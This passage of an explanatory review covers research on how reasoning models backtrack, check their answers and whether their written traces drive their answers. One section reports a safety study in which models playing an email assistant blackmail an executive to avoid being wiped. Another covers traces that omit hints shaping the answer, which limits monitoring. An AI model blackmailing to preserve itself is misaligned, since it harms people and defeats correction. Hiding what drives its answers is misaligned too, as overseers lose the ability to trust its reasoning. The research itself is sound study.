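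The same issue arises within a single task, because harder problems lead to more shifts and more wrong answers. On mathematics, the smallest model was right in 14% of traces with a shift and 33% of those without, a gap of 18 points. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro adjusted for the problem, the gap shrank to about 8 points. On crosswords, traces with a shift were right more often, by 10.5 points, but the same adjustment reduced the difference to 3 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

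Even the remaining 8 points don't show that shifts do harm, because two attempts at the same problem can differ before either shifts. An attempt with an early mistake, for example, gives the model more reason to reconsider and is also more likely to reach a wrong answer. Measuring the effect of the shift itself would require continuing the same half-finished trace both with and without the shift.

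d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro did run an experiment on reconsideration triggered from outside. After a first attempt, they queried the model again with an added sentence that began "Wait, we need to reconsider." Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 8.41 points, from 32.2% to 40.6%. About 50,600 answers went from wrong to right and 23,500 went from right to wrong. The gains were under half a point on crosswords and negligible on Rush Hour.

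They present this as a way to exploit uncertainty, which they measured by how widely the model spread its probability over possible next tokens. The 8.41-point gain, however, is for all attempts, including confident ones. The gain was larger among the most uncertain fifth of attempts, where spontaneous shifts still brought no reliable benefit. But the second query also gave the model another try at the problem, which may have helped regardless of the added sentence.

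The study's main limitation is that its models had little opportunity to behave like R1. They were small and trained for at most 1,000 steps, during which the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on mathematics rose from 31% to 35%. The prompt capped mathematics responses at 750 tokens. It also included an instruction to try again after spotting an error, and the crossword prompt specified the words "Wait, we need to reconsider," so the models may have made some shifts only because they were instructed to.

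d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also tested DeepSeek-R1 itself on MATH-500, and found that it was right in 54% of traces without a shift and 20% of those with one. But Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, measured 92.5% for R1 on the hardest problems of the same set, so the test conditions probably prevented R1 from reasoning at its usual length. The paper also gives two conflicting shift rates for R1, at most 0.25% in one place and 4.96% in another. Its results are decent evidence about small, briefly trained models, but weak evidence about long traces.

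### Early repairs and late clusters

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *The Shape of Overthinking*, studied much longer traces. They collected 6,000 by having Qwen3-8B attempt each of 60 AIME problems 100 times. The same model, with its reasoning mode off, then scored every line from 0 to 100 for how strongly it backtracked, counting repairs, returns and changes of method alike. They grouped backtracks that start within 500 words of each other into "bursts".

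One trace, which ended with the answer 134 instead of the correct 110, contains a burst of four backtracks in four consecutive lines. The model writes that an equation has no solution, then that this contradicts a theorem it used earlier, then that its first steps may be wrong, and finally that the error is in an expansion.

The table gives results for AIME 2024, counting only backtracks that scored at or above a threshold. The ranges come from using thresholds of 50 and 60.

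| | Correct traces | Wrong traces |
|---|---|---|
| Traces with at least one backtrack | 77–80% | 98–99% |
| Typical position of the first backtrack | word 2,500 | word 3,500 |
| Lines that backtrack in the last twentieth of the trace | 1.6–1.7% | 9.5–9.9% |
| Bursts of two or more backtracks per trace | 1.2 | 3.9–4.0 |

Most correct traces backtrack too, but they tend to do it earlier. In wrong traces the backtracking continues to the end and comes in bursts. Wrong traces are also much longer (a median of about 14,900 words against 5,800), which gives them more room for bursts, but length can't explain why a larger share of their late lines backtrack. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also found more bursts in wrong traces from two other models, Phi-4-reasoning and Qwen3.5-9B, and on other question sets. The difference was smaller on graduate-level science questions, where the traces are shorter.

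These comparisons pool all the problems, so hard problems contribute most of the wrong traces. A late burst may also be a symptom of failure rather than a cause, since a model usually keeps revising until it finds a convincing answer.

Backtracking could still be useful as a symptom for deciding when to give up on a trace. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi built an early-exit rule based on it. At a checkpoint such as 2,000 words, a program uses the backtracks so far to estimate the probability that the trace will fail, and abandons the trace if the estimate is too high. At 2,000 words, it never abandons a trace with fewer than two backtracks, because one early repair is normal.

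They tested the rule by replaying finished traces. On AIME 2024, accuracy with no filter was 73.2%, and dropping traces at random would have left it about the same. Applied at 2,000 words, the rule dropped 21.7% of traces, and accuracy among the rest was 73.5%. A fixed limit of 2,000 words gave 10.0%, but that is a weak comparison because the median trace is about 7,300 words long. Applied at 5,000 words, the rule lowered accuracy to 68.2%. It clearly helped only at 12,000 words, where accuracy reached 79.4%, but a plain length limit did slightly better, at 80.6%. Bursts seem to describe failed traces well, but they don't yet identify them early enough to be much use.

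### Promising lines dropped too soon

A model can also abandon an approach that would have worked. Wang and colleagues call this underthinking and looked for it in DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview. On AIME 2024, wrong answers took 225% more tokens than right ones and contained 418% more switches between approaches. The models could have abandoned approaches that would have worked, or they could have kept switching because they never found one.

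Wang and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B split each trace into "thoughts" wherever the text really changed direction. Two smaller models trained on R1's traces then received the problem, one thought and the correct answer, and gave a confidence rating for whether the thought could lead to that answer. A thought counted as correct if either model gave it the top rating. By this measure, over 70% of traces that ended in a wrong answer contained at least one correct thought.

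In a check on 90 thoughts, however, the two judges accepted about 18% of the bad ones. If these errors are independent, a trace with ten bad thoughts has a 1 − 0.82^10 = 86% chance of appearing to contain a good one. Much of the 70% could therefore come from judging errors.

Wang and colleagues also defined an underthinking score for each wrong answer:

score = 1 − (tokens up to the end of the first correct thought) / (all tokens in the response)

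The score is 0 if there is no correct thought. In one response of 7,681 tokens, the first correct thought ended at token 411, so the score is 1 − 411/7,681 = 0.946. R1's wrong answers averaged 0.65 on the hardest MATH-500 problems and 0.37 on AIME 2024. These scores depend on the same judges, so they are probably too high as well.

Better evidence comes from changing how often a model switches. A model computes token probabilities from numerical scores. Wang and colleagues subtracted 3 from the scores of words such as "alternatively" during the first 600 tokens of each thought. This divides the odds of such a word by e³, or about 20, so a 50% chance becomes about 5%. The table shows the results on AIME 2024, averaged over 32 attempts per problem.

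| Model | Accuracy without and with the penalty | Switching words per trace |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 38.3% → 44.1% | 16.1 → 13.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 61.4% → 64.1% | 8.2 → 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.8% → 74.8% | 13.8 → 5.7 |

All three models improved, so at least some switches were harmful. But R1 lost more than half of its switching words and gained only one point, which suggests that most of those switches made little difference. Telling R1 in the prompt to finish every idea didn't help (72.4%).

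Later results are less encouraging. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SteadyThought*, tried the penalty on four models, and average accuracy over four test sets rose by 0.05 to 1.75 points. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 62.1% to 58.3%, but the test has only 30 problems, so a change of this size could be noise. They also tested a blunter method that suppresses words such as "wait" throughout the trace. It lowered the AIME 2024 accuracy of a 14-billion-parameter model trained on R1's traces by 11 points but made almost no difference to Qwen3-32B. *SmartSwitch* (2025) likewise treats switching as a problem only when it is hasty, and finds hasty switching more often on harder problems and in wrong answers.

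### Telling useful backtracking from useless

Whether a backtrack is useful seems to depend mostly on whether the abandoned approach was failing. If it was, the model gets a chance to recover; otherwise, it wastes a workable approach. Neither the word "wait" nor the number of backtracks shows which of these happened.

Woodward and colleagues' results show how little we can learn from counting backtracks. Reinforcement learning on quantum field theory problems barely changed their model's average number of backtracks per trace (24.2 before, 23.9 after). But the average rose from 12.9 to 20.6 in correct traces and fell from 31.4 to 27.7 in wrong ones. Woodward and colleagues suggest that training moved the effort to problems the model can solve. A simpler explanation may be that the trained model solved more problems, and the newly solved ones were probably harder and needed longer traces.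 Correct traces did grow by half, and backtracks per thousand tokens in them hardly changed (3.6 before, 3.8 after).

Peng and colleagues tested more directly whether abandoned lines of work were worth continuing. At each point where a model switched, they made it finish the thought it was leaving, while suppressing words such as "wait" and "but". If this led to the right answer, they trained the model to prefer the completed version over what it had originally written. They left out thoughts that didn't lead to the right answer, so the training discouraged switching only where continuing would have worked. Average accuracy on the four test sets rose by 1.9 to 4.0 points, and traces became 19% to 35% shorter.

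A model trained this way might persist with a wrong approach, so Peng and colleagues also made models continue from an incorrect first thought. After training, Qwen3-8B reached the right answer in 26.6% of these cases, up from 23.5%, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from 13.2% to 20.3%. Both models therefore recovered slightly more often, even though they had learned to switch less often overall.

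## Checking an answer already reached

Reasoning models rarely stop at their first answer. After solving x² − 5x − 24 = 0 and getting 8 and −3, a model may put both numbers back into the equation, solve it again with the quadratic formula, and state the same result each time. Because the model already has an answer when it starts checking, researchers can compare its answers before and after the check.

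### Few checks change the answer

*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for eight open-weight models, including DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. Each model produced 3,427 rollouts on five sets of mathematics problems. A language model then read every trace line by line and recorded each candidate answer, and a program marked the candidates right or wrong. The text between one candidate and the next counts as a check. A check is confirmatory if the answer stays the same and corrective if a wrong answer becomes right. It can also replace a right answer with a wrong one, or one wrong answer with another.

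Over 90% of the checks were confirmatory, and for most models less than 2% were corrective. Final answers were only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than first ones. Kang and colleagues report that the models used 17% to 48% of their tokens to achieve this gain, although the average token counts they list for each model imply 15% to 41%.

The 2% figure understates how useful checking is, because a check can be corrective only if the answer before it is wrong. Suppose 100 traces each contain six candidate answers, and therefore five checks. If the first check corrects a wrong answer in ten of the traces and no other check corrects anything, only 10 of the 500 checks (2%) are corrective, but they change 10% of the final answers.

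Comparing how often the first and final answers are wrong is more informative. The table does this for four of the models, using accuracy figures from Kang and colleagues.

| Model | Wrong answers on AIME 2025, first → final | Wrong answers on MATH-500, first → final |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 32.1% → 29.2% | 7.8% → 2.6% |
| Magistral-Small | 29.6% → 27.1% | 6.0% → 3.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 25.5% → 23.0% | 9.1% → 6.1% |
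| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 14.2% → 13.8% | 4.8% → 1.6% |

Checking removed between a third and two thirds of these models' errors on the easier MATH-500 problems, but at most a tenth on AIME 2025. Some of the corrections on MATH-500 may not be real, because human reviewers disagreed with about 6% of the extracted candidates. If the extraction mistakes an intermediate number for an answer, a correct answer later in the trace will look like a correction.

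An experiment on Qwen3-8B suggests that many of the corrections are real. Kang and colleagues trained a small model to detect candidate answers and stopped each trace at the first one. On MATH-500, this cut token use by 49% but raised the error rate from 2.6% to 5.6%. Across all five sets, it reduced token use by about 30% and accuracy by 3.8 points. When another small model predicted from the question alone whether to allow more checking, those reductions shrank to 24.5% and 2.9 points.

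The study also leaves out every check that comes before the first candidate. A model that writes "8 × 3 = 21. No, 24" while factoring has caught an error, but the correction shows up only as a better first answer. On AIME 2025, 77% of Qwen3-8B's tokens come before the first candidate, and the model stated fewer candidates per trace than on MATH-500 (3.7 against 6.9). Kang and colleagues read this as a sign that models check most on the problems where they need it least, but on hard problems the models may do more of their checking before the first candidate.

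### Training on checks improves the first answer

Checks rarely correct anything, yet models learn a lot from traces full of them. To find out why, Kang and colleagues took correct rollouts in which the right answer came up more than six times. They cut each trace after its first candidate answer, its second, and so on up to the sixth, and had the model that wrote the trace give a final answer from each cut. This produced six training sets of 28 million tokens each. Because traces with more checks are longer, the set cut after the sixth candidate covered only about half as many problems as the set cut after the first (3,405 against 6,754).

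Two ordinary chat models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, were then trained to imitate these traces. When the traces came from Qwen3-8B, models trained on the six-candidate set were 4.05 points more accurate than those trained on the one-candidate set. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points and later checks for 0.3. With traces from DeepSeek-R1, better first answers added 2.65 points and later checks added 1.15.

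Kang and colleagues suggest that repeated checks expose a model to several ways of solving the same problem. The model might also have learned to check its steps earlier, which would count as a better first try in this study. But the text before the first candidate answer did not get longer, which is some evidence against the second explanation.

Training on examples of successful correction brought no extra benefit. The share of training traces with a corrective check ranged from none to all, but accuracy varied by at most 1.7 points and showed no trend. The models followed a wrong candidate answer with a right one only about 4% to 6% of the time, whatever that share was. Reinforcement learning also improved mainly the first answer. In two models that Kang and colleagues compared before and after this training, first answers improved by 4.6 and 7.7 points, and later checks added only 0.3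 and 0.1 points.

### Confidence and the decision to check again

The same repetition occurs outside mathematics. In *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) studied three 32-billion-parameter models (Qwen3, Olmo 3 and a Qwen model trained on R1's traces) on questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. Depending on the model, 84% to 89% of rollouts contained only one distinct answer, but that answer appeared five to nine times on average.

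Cheng and colleagues suspected that a model keeps checking until some internal measure of confidence is high enough. They looked for that measure in the network's hidden states, the long lists of numbers that it computes at each token:

1. After each candidate answer in a trace, they added the words "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is".
2. They read off the probability of each digit as the next token and took the weighted average. A model that gives 6 and 8 equal probability, and nothing to the other digits, has a confidence of 7.
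3. They split the candidates at the median confidence and took 100 from each half.
4. They averaged the hidden states at the end of the added sentence for each group, then subtracted the low-confidence average from the high-confidence one. The difference is the "confidence direction".

Adding a multiple of this direction to the hidden states while the model writes pushes it towards high confidence, and subtracting it pushes it towards low confidence. The immediate effect is to change the probability of words such as "wait" and "but". In normal traces, such a word follows at least half of the candidate answers in the middle of a trace but only about 2% of the last ones. Pushing the model towards low confidence at the end of a candidate answer raised the probability of such a word by 36 to 42 percentage points, and pushing it towards high confidence lowered the probability by 22 to 34 points.

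Cheng and colleagues also applied the push throughout the rest of the trace. Starting from candidates in the middle of a trace, a push towards high confidence shortened the remaining text by about 1,300 tokens and removed about four restatements. A push towards low confidence added about 2,500 tokens and nearly five restatements. Accuracy hardly changed with either push, so many of the restatements were probably unnecessary.

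When Cheng and colleagues applied a weak push toward confidence from the first token, traces became 8% to 20% shorter, but average accuracy fell by 0.4 to 2.3 points. Waiting until the model had written 5,000 tokens avoided much of that loss, but shortened the traces only about a third to a half as much.

These experiments show that the direction can control rechecking, but models may not normally use it to decide whether to recheck. In Qwen3 and Olmo 3, hidden states lay further along the direction at the candidate answers where the model stopped. The model trained on R1's traces showed no such correlation, even though pushing along the direction also worked in that model. Models also sometimes stopped with a remark about how much time they had spent, which sounds more like giving up than confidence.

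### Internal signs that an answer is right

A confident model can still be wrong. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, therefore looked for information about correctness itself. They collected candidate answers from six open-weight models, five trained on R1's traces plus QwQ-32B, and had Gemini 2.0 Flash mark them right or wrong. They then trained a probe, a small classifier that takes the hidden state at the end of the text containing a candidate and estimates the probability that the candidate is right. (Other probes predict *which* answer a model will give, a separate question.)

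For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on R1's traces, the probe classified up to 79% of candidates on MATH problems correctly. Always guessing "right" would do nearly as well, because about 77% of the model's candidates were right. Ranking is a better measure of the probe, and it scored a randomly chosen right candidate above a randomly chosen wrong one 84% of the time. Its probabilities were also well calibrated, differing from the actual success rates by about 3 percentage points on average.

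To test whether the model makes full use of this information, Zhang and colleagues stopped a trace as soon as the probe's estimate passed a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, accuracy stayed at 88.6% and the model wrote 19% fewer tokens. A threshold of 0.85 reduced tokens by 24% and lowered accuracy by 0.4 points. Stopping after a fixed number of candidates gave about 82.5% accuracy, compared with 87.4% for the probe at similar length.

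The probe's accuracy may come partly from detecting easy problems, on which most answers are right, so it doesn't establish that the model can tell whether each answer is right. Consistent with this, the probe's accuracy was already within 14 points of its peak when the model had written the first tenth of the text leading to a candidate answer. The signal also depends on the subject. A probe trained on grade-school arithmetic was barely better than chance on logic puzzles, ranking a right answer above a wrong one 56% of the time.

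### When a check is worth its cost

A check that leaves the answer alone can still be useful if it justifies more confidence in it. How much depends on two error rates. The *false-accept rate* is the share of wrong answers that pass the check, and the *false-reject rate* is the share of right answers that fail it. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right, and its checker has a false-accept rate of 30% and a false-reject rate of 10%. (All the numbers in this example are made up.)

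| | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the check | 72 | 6 |
| Fail the check | 8 | 14 |

Answers that pass the check are right 92% of the time (72 out of 78), compared with 80% of all answers. Suppose that using a right answer gains 1 point and using a wrong one loses 9. Without the check, it would be best to use none of the answers, since using all 100 would lose 100 points (80 − 180). Using only those that pass gains 18 points (72 − 54), so each of the 100 checks is worth up to 0.18 points, even though none of them has changed an answer.

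If the model tries again after each failed check, the number of right answers may also change:

gain in accuracy = (1 − p)(1 − a)c − p · r · d

Here p is the accuracy of the first answers, a the false-accept rate and r the false-reject rate. A new attempt corrects a wrong answer with probability c and makes a correct answer wrong with probability d. With c = 0.3 and d = 0.1, the gain is 0.042 − 0.008, or 3.4 points. With the same checker, the gain shrinks as p rises and reaches zero at about 95%, above which checking lowers accuracy.

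A second check with the same error rates would raise the 92% to 97% if its mistakes were independent of the first check's, but would add nothing if it repeated them. When a model restates its answer eight times in one trace, with all its earlier reasoning in view, the checks are probably far from independent.

### Training models to find their own mistakes

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang and colleagues, 2023), which appeared before the first reasoning models, found that language models rarely fix their own reasoning errors without outside feedback. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) recounts how researchers have since trained models to correct themselves, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning over several rounds.

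Their experiments suggest that the problem remains even in a reasoning model unless its training targets checking. Qwen3-8B wrote a solution, then checked it and revised it using its own feedback for up to 20 rounds. The scores it gave itself kept rising while its accuracy stalled.

An error is easier to find with a correct solution at hand, so Wu and Raghunathan showed the model a reference solution while it criticised an attempt, then trained it to produce similar criticism without the reference. They also rewarded correct verdicts. On mathematics problems that Qwen3-8B rarely solved, accuracy in the last round was 27.4% with the trained checker and 20.6% with the untrained one. On the hardest science questions, it was 21.0% with the trained checker and 2.1% with the untrained one.

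Both the verdict and the quality of the criticism mattered. In one test, Wu and Raghunathan told the model truthfully whether each solution was right. Adding the untrained checker's criticism raised accuracy on the hard mathematics problems by 5.2 points, and using the trained checker's instead added another 3.2. They also trained the model that writes the solutions while it received such feedback. The accuracy of its *first* attempts on these problems, with no checker present, rose from 36.7% to 47.7%. As in the experiments of Kang and colleagues, training that involved checks improved the answers the model gave before any checking.

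Proofs need this kind of checking more than numerical answers do, because a program can't grade an ordinary written proof by comparing its last line with an answer key. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found that a model asked to write and assess a proof in one go tended to call it correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. To train that verifier, mathematicians scored sample proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor gaps) or 0 (fatally flawed), and the verifier received more reward the closer its score was to theirs.

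This reward has a loophole, since a verifier can give a bad proof the right score while inventing flaws that aren't there. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a "meta-verifier" to judge whether the reported flaws were real and justified the score. They then trained the proof writer to assess its own work:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (accuracy of self-score × quality of self-analysis)

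A fatally flawed proof receives a reward of 0 if the model claims it is perfect, and 0.24 if the model admits the flaws and explains them properly. A correct proof with an accurate assessment receives the full reward of 1, so the model gains much more by fixing the flaws than by admitting them.

In their most intensive setup, Shao and colleagues had the model write 64 proofs of each problem and check each proof 64 times. It then rewrote the best proofs in response to the criticism, for up to 16 rounds. Mathematicians marked the results, and the model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. The results depend on thousands of checks and many attempts as well as on the training, and the contest scores don't separate these contributions.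 Smaller models can need just as much checking. The 30-billion-parameter model in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) ran the same procedure with 128 proofs and 64 checks of each.

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a related system that NVIDIA entered in the 2026 IMO. The team dropped the reward for self-analysis from reinforcement learning and relied on separate checks afterwards. The system scored 30 of 42 points, one more than the gold-medal threshold. The reward may therefore not be essential, although another model in the system had learned from examples that included self-assessments.

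They also measured the error rates of their checkers on 300 proofs, using a jury of three outside models as the standard. Their final rule accepted a proof only if all 16 judgments, eight from each of two models, gave it full marks. It accepted 1.1% of the wrong proofs and rejected 81.3% of the right ones. This suited the system because a rejected proof could still be revised, while an accepted one ended the search. Requiring full marks from only 14 of the 16 judgments would have cut false rejections to 59.4% but let through 17% of the wrong proofs.

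Checkers can all make the same mistake. One accepted proof relied on a symmetry that doesn't exist, and a counterexample refutes its conclusion. It had received full marks in all 16 judgments and in eight more from a third model. In the contest itself, the checkers' scores implied about 32 points rather than 30, because they overrated the proofs of Problems 3 and 6. The outside jury of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic overrated the same two proofs.

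## Whether the written text produces the answer

Counts of alternatives, backtracks and checks describe what a model writes, but the model might reach the same answer without using any of that text. Researchers test whether the text contributes by changing it and seeing whether the answer changes.

### Cutting, deleting, corrupting and resampling

In a trace from *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025), a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's traces has to work out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first calculates 20, because there are five base-16 digits and each takes four binary digits. In sentence 13 it switches to converting the number to decimal. It gets 419,430, calculates that this takes 19 binary digits, flags the conflict with 20 and checks its arithmetic. It then explains the conflict by finding that the leading 6 is 110 in binary,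 not 0110.

Researchers can stop a trace after a given sentence and force an immediate answer. If the model already gives its final answer at that point, it didn't need the remaining text to reach it. But this method underrates sentences that begin a step the model carries out later. Right after sentence 13, the model has only announced the conversion, so a forced answer is no better than before, and Bogdan and colleagues found that forced answers don't reveal this sentence's importance.

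Deleting part of a trace has a different weakness. If the answer changes, the model was probably using the deleted part, although the gap itself may have confused it. We learn much less if the answer stays the same. For example, deleting the line with 419,430 from the finished trace would leave the later check, which computes the same number, and several statements that the answer is 19. If the model is allowed to keep writing after the deletion, it can also just redo the conversion.

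Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (July 2026) describes a 2025 study from Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, in which 30% to 60% of the steps in open-weight models' traces had "minimal causal impact" on answers to mathematics questions. Removing half of the steps barely affected accuracy. Those steps may have done nothing, or the trace may have contained the same information elsewhere.

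Researchers can also corrupt a line, for example by changing 419,430 to 219,430, which takes only 18 binary digits instead of 19. If the model then answers 18, it must be using the written number. An answer of 19 is ambiguous, because the model may not have used the number or may have corrected the error.

In the last method, resampling, researchers discard a sentence and everything after it, then let the model write many new continuations from that point. This takes far more computation, but all the new text is the model's own, and the result is a distribution of answers instead of a single one.

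### Plans and backtracks steer the answer

Bogdan and colleagues resampled from the sentences of 20 traces, one right and one wrong for each of ten competition problems. For each sentence S, they compared 100 rollouts that kept S with 100 that started just before it. From the second group they used only rollouts in which the replacement for S had a different meaning, as judged by a program that scores the similarity of sentences. The importance of S is the distance between the two sets of final answers:

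importance(S) = D[answers after a different sentence ‖ answers after S]

D[p ‖ q] = Σ p(a) · ln(p(a) / q(a)), summed over all answers a

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, which is zero when they are identical. As a made-up example, suppose the model always answers 19 or 20, and answers 19 in 80% of rollouts that contain sentence 13 but in only 40% of rollouts without it. Then D = 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 · ln(0.6/0.2) = 0.38. If the model answered 19 in 78% of rollouts without the sentence, D would be only 0.001.

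In the resampling test, sentences that set out a plan, express doubt or backtrack were more important than recalled facts or calculations. When the model was forced to answer straight away, calculations ranked highest. The two rankings are compatible because a calculation changes what the model can answer at that point, but once the model has decided to convert a number to decimal, for example, it will usually do the conversion. A calculation the model needs can therefore score low in the resampling test, because the model would probably have written something equivalent anyway.

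This is better evidence about backtracking than the comparisons of right and wrong traces in earlier sections, because both sets of rollouts have the same problem and opening text. It suggests that a decision to reconsider can change a trace's final answer. It doesn't show that reconsidering usually helps, because D measures the size of a change but not its direction.

The sample is also small and unusual. Bogdan and colleagues chose problems that the model solves between 25% and 75% of the time, because the method needs answers that vary. No sentence could score above zero on a problem the model always gets right.

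### Ideas that return after removal

If the model rewrites a missing idea two lines later, resampling once will underestimate how much the idea matters. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, therefore resampled again whenever a similar sentence reappeared. They call the number of rounds an idea survives its "resilience". A stricter version of the measure, importance++, uses only rollouts from which the idea has disappeared completely:

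importance++(S) = D[answers when nothing like S occurs from that point on ‖ answers after S]

Macar and colleagues tested this on a scenario from safety research. The model plays an email assistant at a company and learns from the inbox that an executive is having an affair and will wipe the model at 5 pm. Four open-weight models, including Qwen3-235B and the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, sometimes responded with blackmail. The researchers analysed 20 blackmail traces from each.

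Removing statements like "My primary goal is survival" hardly affected the outcome, although many of the traces contain them and they look like the reason for the blackmail. These statements disappeared after one to four rounds, fewer than for any other kind of sentence. Their importance++ was 0.001 to 0.003, comparable to a change from 80% to 78% or 77%. Sentences that set out a plan mattered more, although all kinds of sentence had seemed about equally important under the ordinary measure.

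The result for plans follows partly from how it is measured, because a rollout that never mentions threatening the executive can hardly end in a threat. The result for survival statements doesn't have this problem, but it is about sentences, not necessarily motives. The emails about the wipe are still in the prompt, so a model could react to them without writing about survival. Macar and colleagues call the finding suggestive, not definitive.

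They also compared resampling with cruder edits by inserting sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns and similar thoughts into the traces. Sentences that they wrote by hand or copied from other traces had little effect on how often the model resorted to blackmail. Sentences with similar meanings that the model itself produced at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail. Yet the handwritten sentences changed the next few lines almost as often (65% of the time, against 67%), so the model may have returned to its original plan later. Experiments that corrupt a trace with foreign text could therefore understate how much the trace influences the model's behavior.

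### Influences that a trace leaves out

A trace can affect the answer and still omit something important. The usual test for omissions adds a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B but never mentions the professor, its trace has left out something that influenced the answer. Anthropic used this test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) and concluded that traces are useful for monitoring but not sufficient on their own.

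Measured rates of omission depend heavily on the type of hint and the scoring method. *Lie to Me* (2026) covers open-weight models such as gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.5-27B. With Claude Sonnet as the judge, traces were scored as acknowledging hints that involved breaking rules almost 80% of the time, one kind of hint that relied on social pressure 35.5% of the time, and another, labelled sycophancy, 53.9% of the time. A second scoring method put the sycophancy figure at 97.3%, a disagreement so large that a single "faithfulness" rate for a model means little.

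Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that such tests measure whether a trace is complete, which is a different matter from whether the model uses it. They separated the two by combining questions and traces in ways that would not normally occur:

direct effect = p(hinted answer | question with hint, original trace) − p(hinted answer | question without hint, original trace)

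indirect effect = p(hinted answer | question without hint, trace written under the hint) − p(hinted answer | question without hint, original trace)

The "original trace" is the one the model wrote without the hint. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that the model gives the hinted answer 10% of the time with the original question and trace. Adding only the hint to the question raises this to 30%, and replacing only the trace with the one written with the hint raises it to 45%. The direct effect is then 20 points and the indirect effect 35, so the text carries much of the hint's influence even if it never mentions the hint.

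With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero on every task for three small chat models, even though their traces didn't mention the professor. For Qwen3-32B, the only reasoning model in the study, the traces accounted for some of the professor hint's effect on only one of two question sets. When the hint was in the question's metadata, Qwen3-32B's traces made the hinted answer less likely.

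The program that checked whether a trace mentioned the hint caught only 31% of the mentions that people found. Zaman and Srivastava repeated other parts of their analysis on traces without any of the hint's words, and their conclusions held.

They also sampled many traces per question and found that, for one model, at least one of 16 mentioned the professor almost 90% of the time. They take this as a sign that the other traces are merely incomplete. But a model that mentions the professor in 13% of its traces would reach 1 − 0.87^16 = 89%, so the 90% figure is weaker evidence than it looks.

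Macar and colleagues studied how a hint affects the answer when the trace doesn't mention it. They took 40 questions on which a professor's hint made the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model more likely to choose a wrong answer. For each question, they picked one trace that gave that answer without mentioning the hint. They then gave the model the question without the hint, followed by the first sentence of the trace, then the first two, and so on, sampling 100 continuations each time. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as more of the trace was included, instead of jumping at one sentence. The model also wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it had seen a hint.

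This experiment doesn't rule out that the model just decided on the hinted answer and invented a justification, because that text might also persuade a second reader. Macar and colleagues prefer to describe the process as "nudged reasoning", in which the hint slightly biases many small choices about which facts to recall and when to reconsider. On that account, there may be no single false sentence for an overseer to find.

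### Training on traces from the wrong problem

The strongest evidence against taking traces at face value comes from models trained on deliberately irrelevant traces. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained transformers of about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Each training example contained a maze, a trace from the A* search algorithm and a correct path. A* always continues from the cell with the lowest sum of steps taken so far and estimated distance to the goal. Every line of the trace records an exact operation, so a program can replay the trace and detect any illegal move.

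Valmeekam and colleagues then trained other models on the same mazes and paths but shuffled the traces, so that each maze came with the search record from a different maze. The table gives the share of test mazes for which each model found a valid path.

| Training mazes | Test mazes | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridors without loops | Same type | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Corridors without loops | Open caves | 0.0% | 11.7% |
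| Randomly placed walls | Same type | 56.2% | 89.1% |
| Randomly placed walls | Open caves | 62.1% | 95.4% |

Without traces, a model trained on corridors solved only 10.0% of the corridor mazes, so traces helped a great deal even when they were about the wrong maze. This also weakens an argument from the first section. Gandhi and colleagues' Countdown model did better after training on written-out searches than after training on solutions alone, but that comparison can't show that the content of the searches was responsible. Training a third model on searches swapped between problems would have helped to settle this.

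After reinforcement learning that rewarded correct paths, the model trained on random-wall mazes with correct traces solved 89.1% of mazes of that type, up from 56.2%. But the share of its correct paths that followed a fully valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%, so rewarding the answer did not keep the traces fully valid. A mostly sound search could fail this test, because one illegal operation invalidates an entire trace.

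None of this shows that the model trained on correct traces ignores what it writes. It may follow its written search, while the model trained on swapped traces reaches a similar score by learning to disregard the trace and working out the path internally, with the extra tokens giving it more room to compute. When Valmeekam and colleagues mixed correct and swapped traces in the training data, accuracy dropped, then recovered as the share of swapped traces approached 100%. They conclude that consistency matters more than meaning, but the result also fits the explanation above, since a mixture would make it harder for a model to learn either to rely on the trace's content or to disregard it.

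### From maze models to large language models

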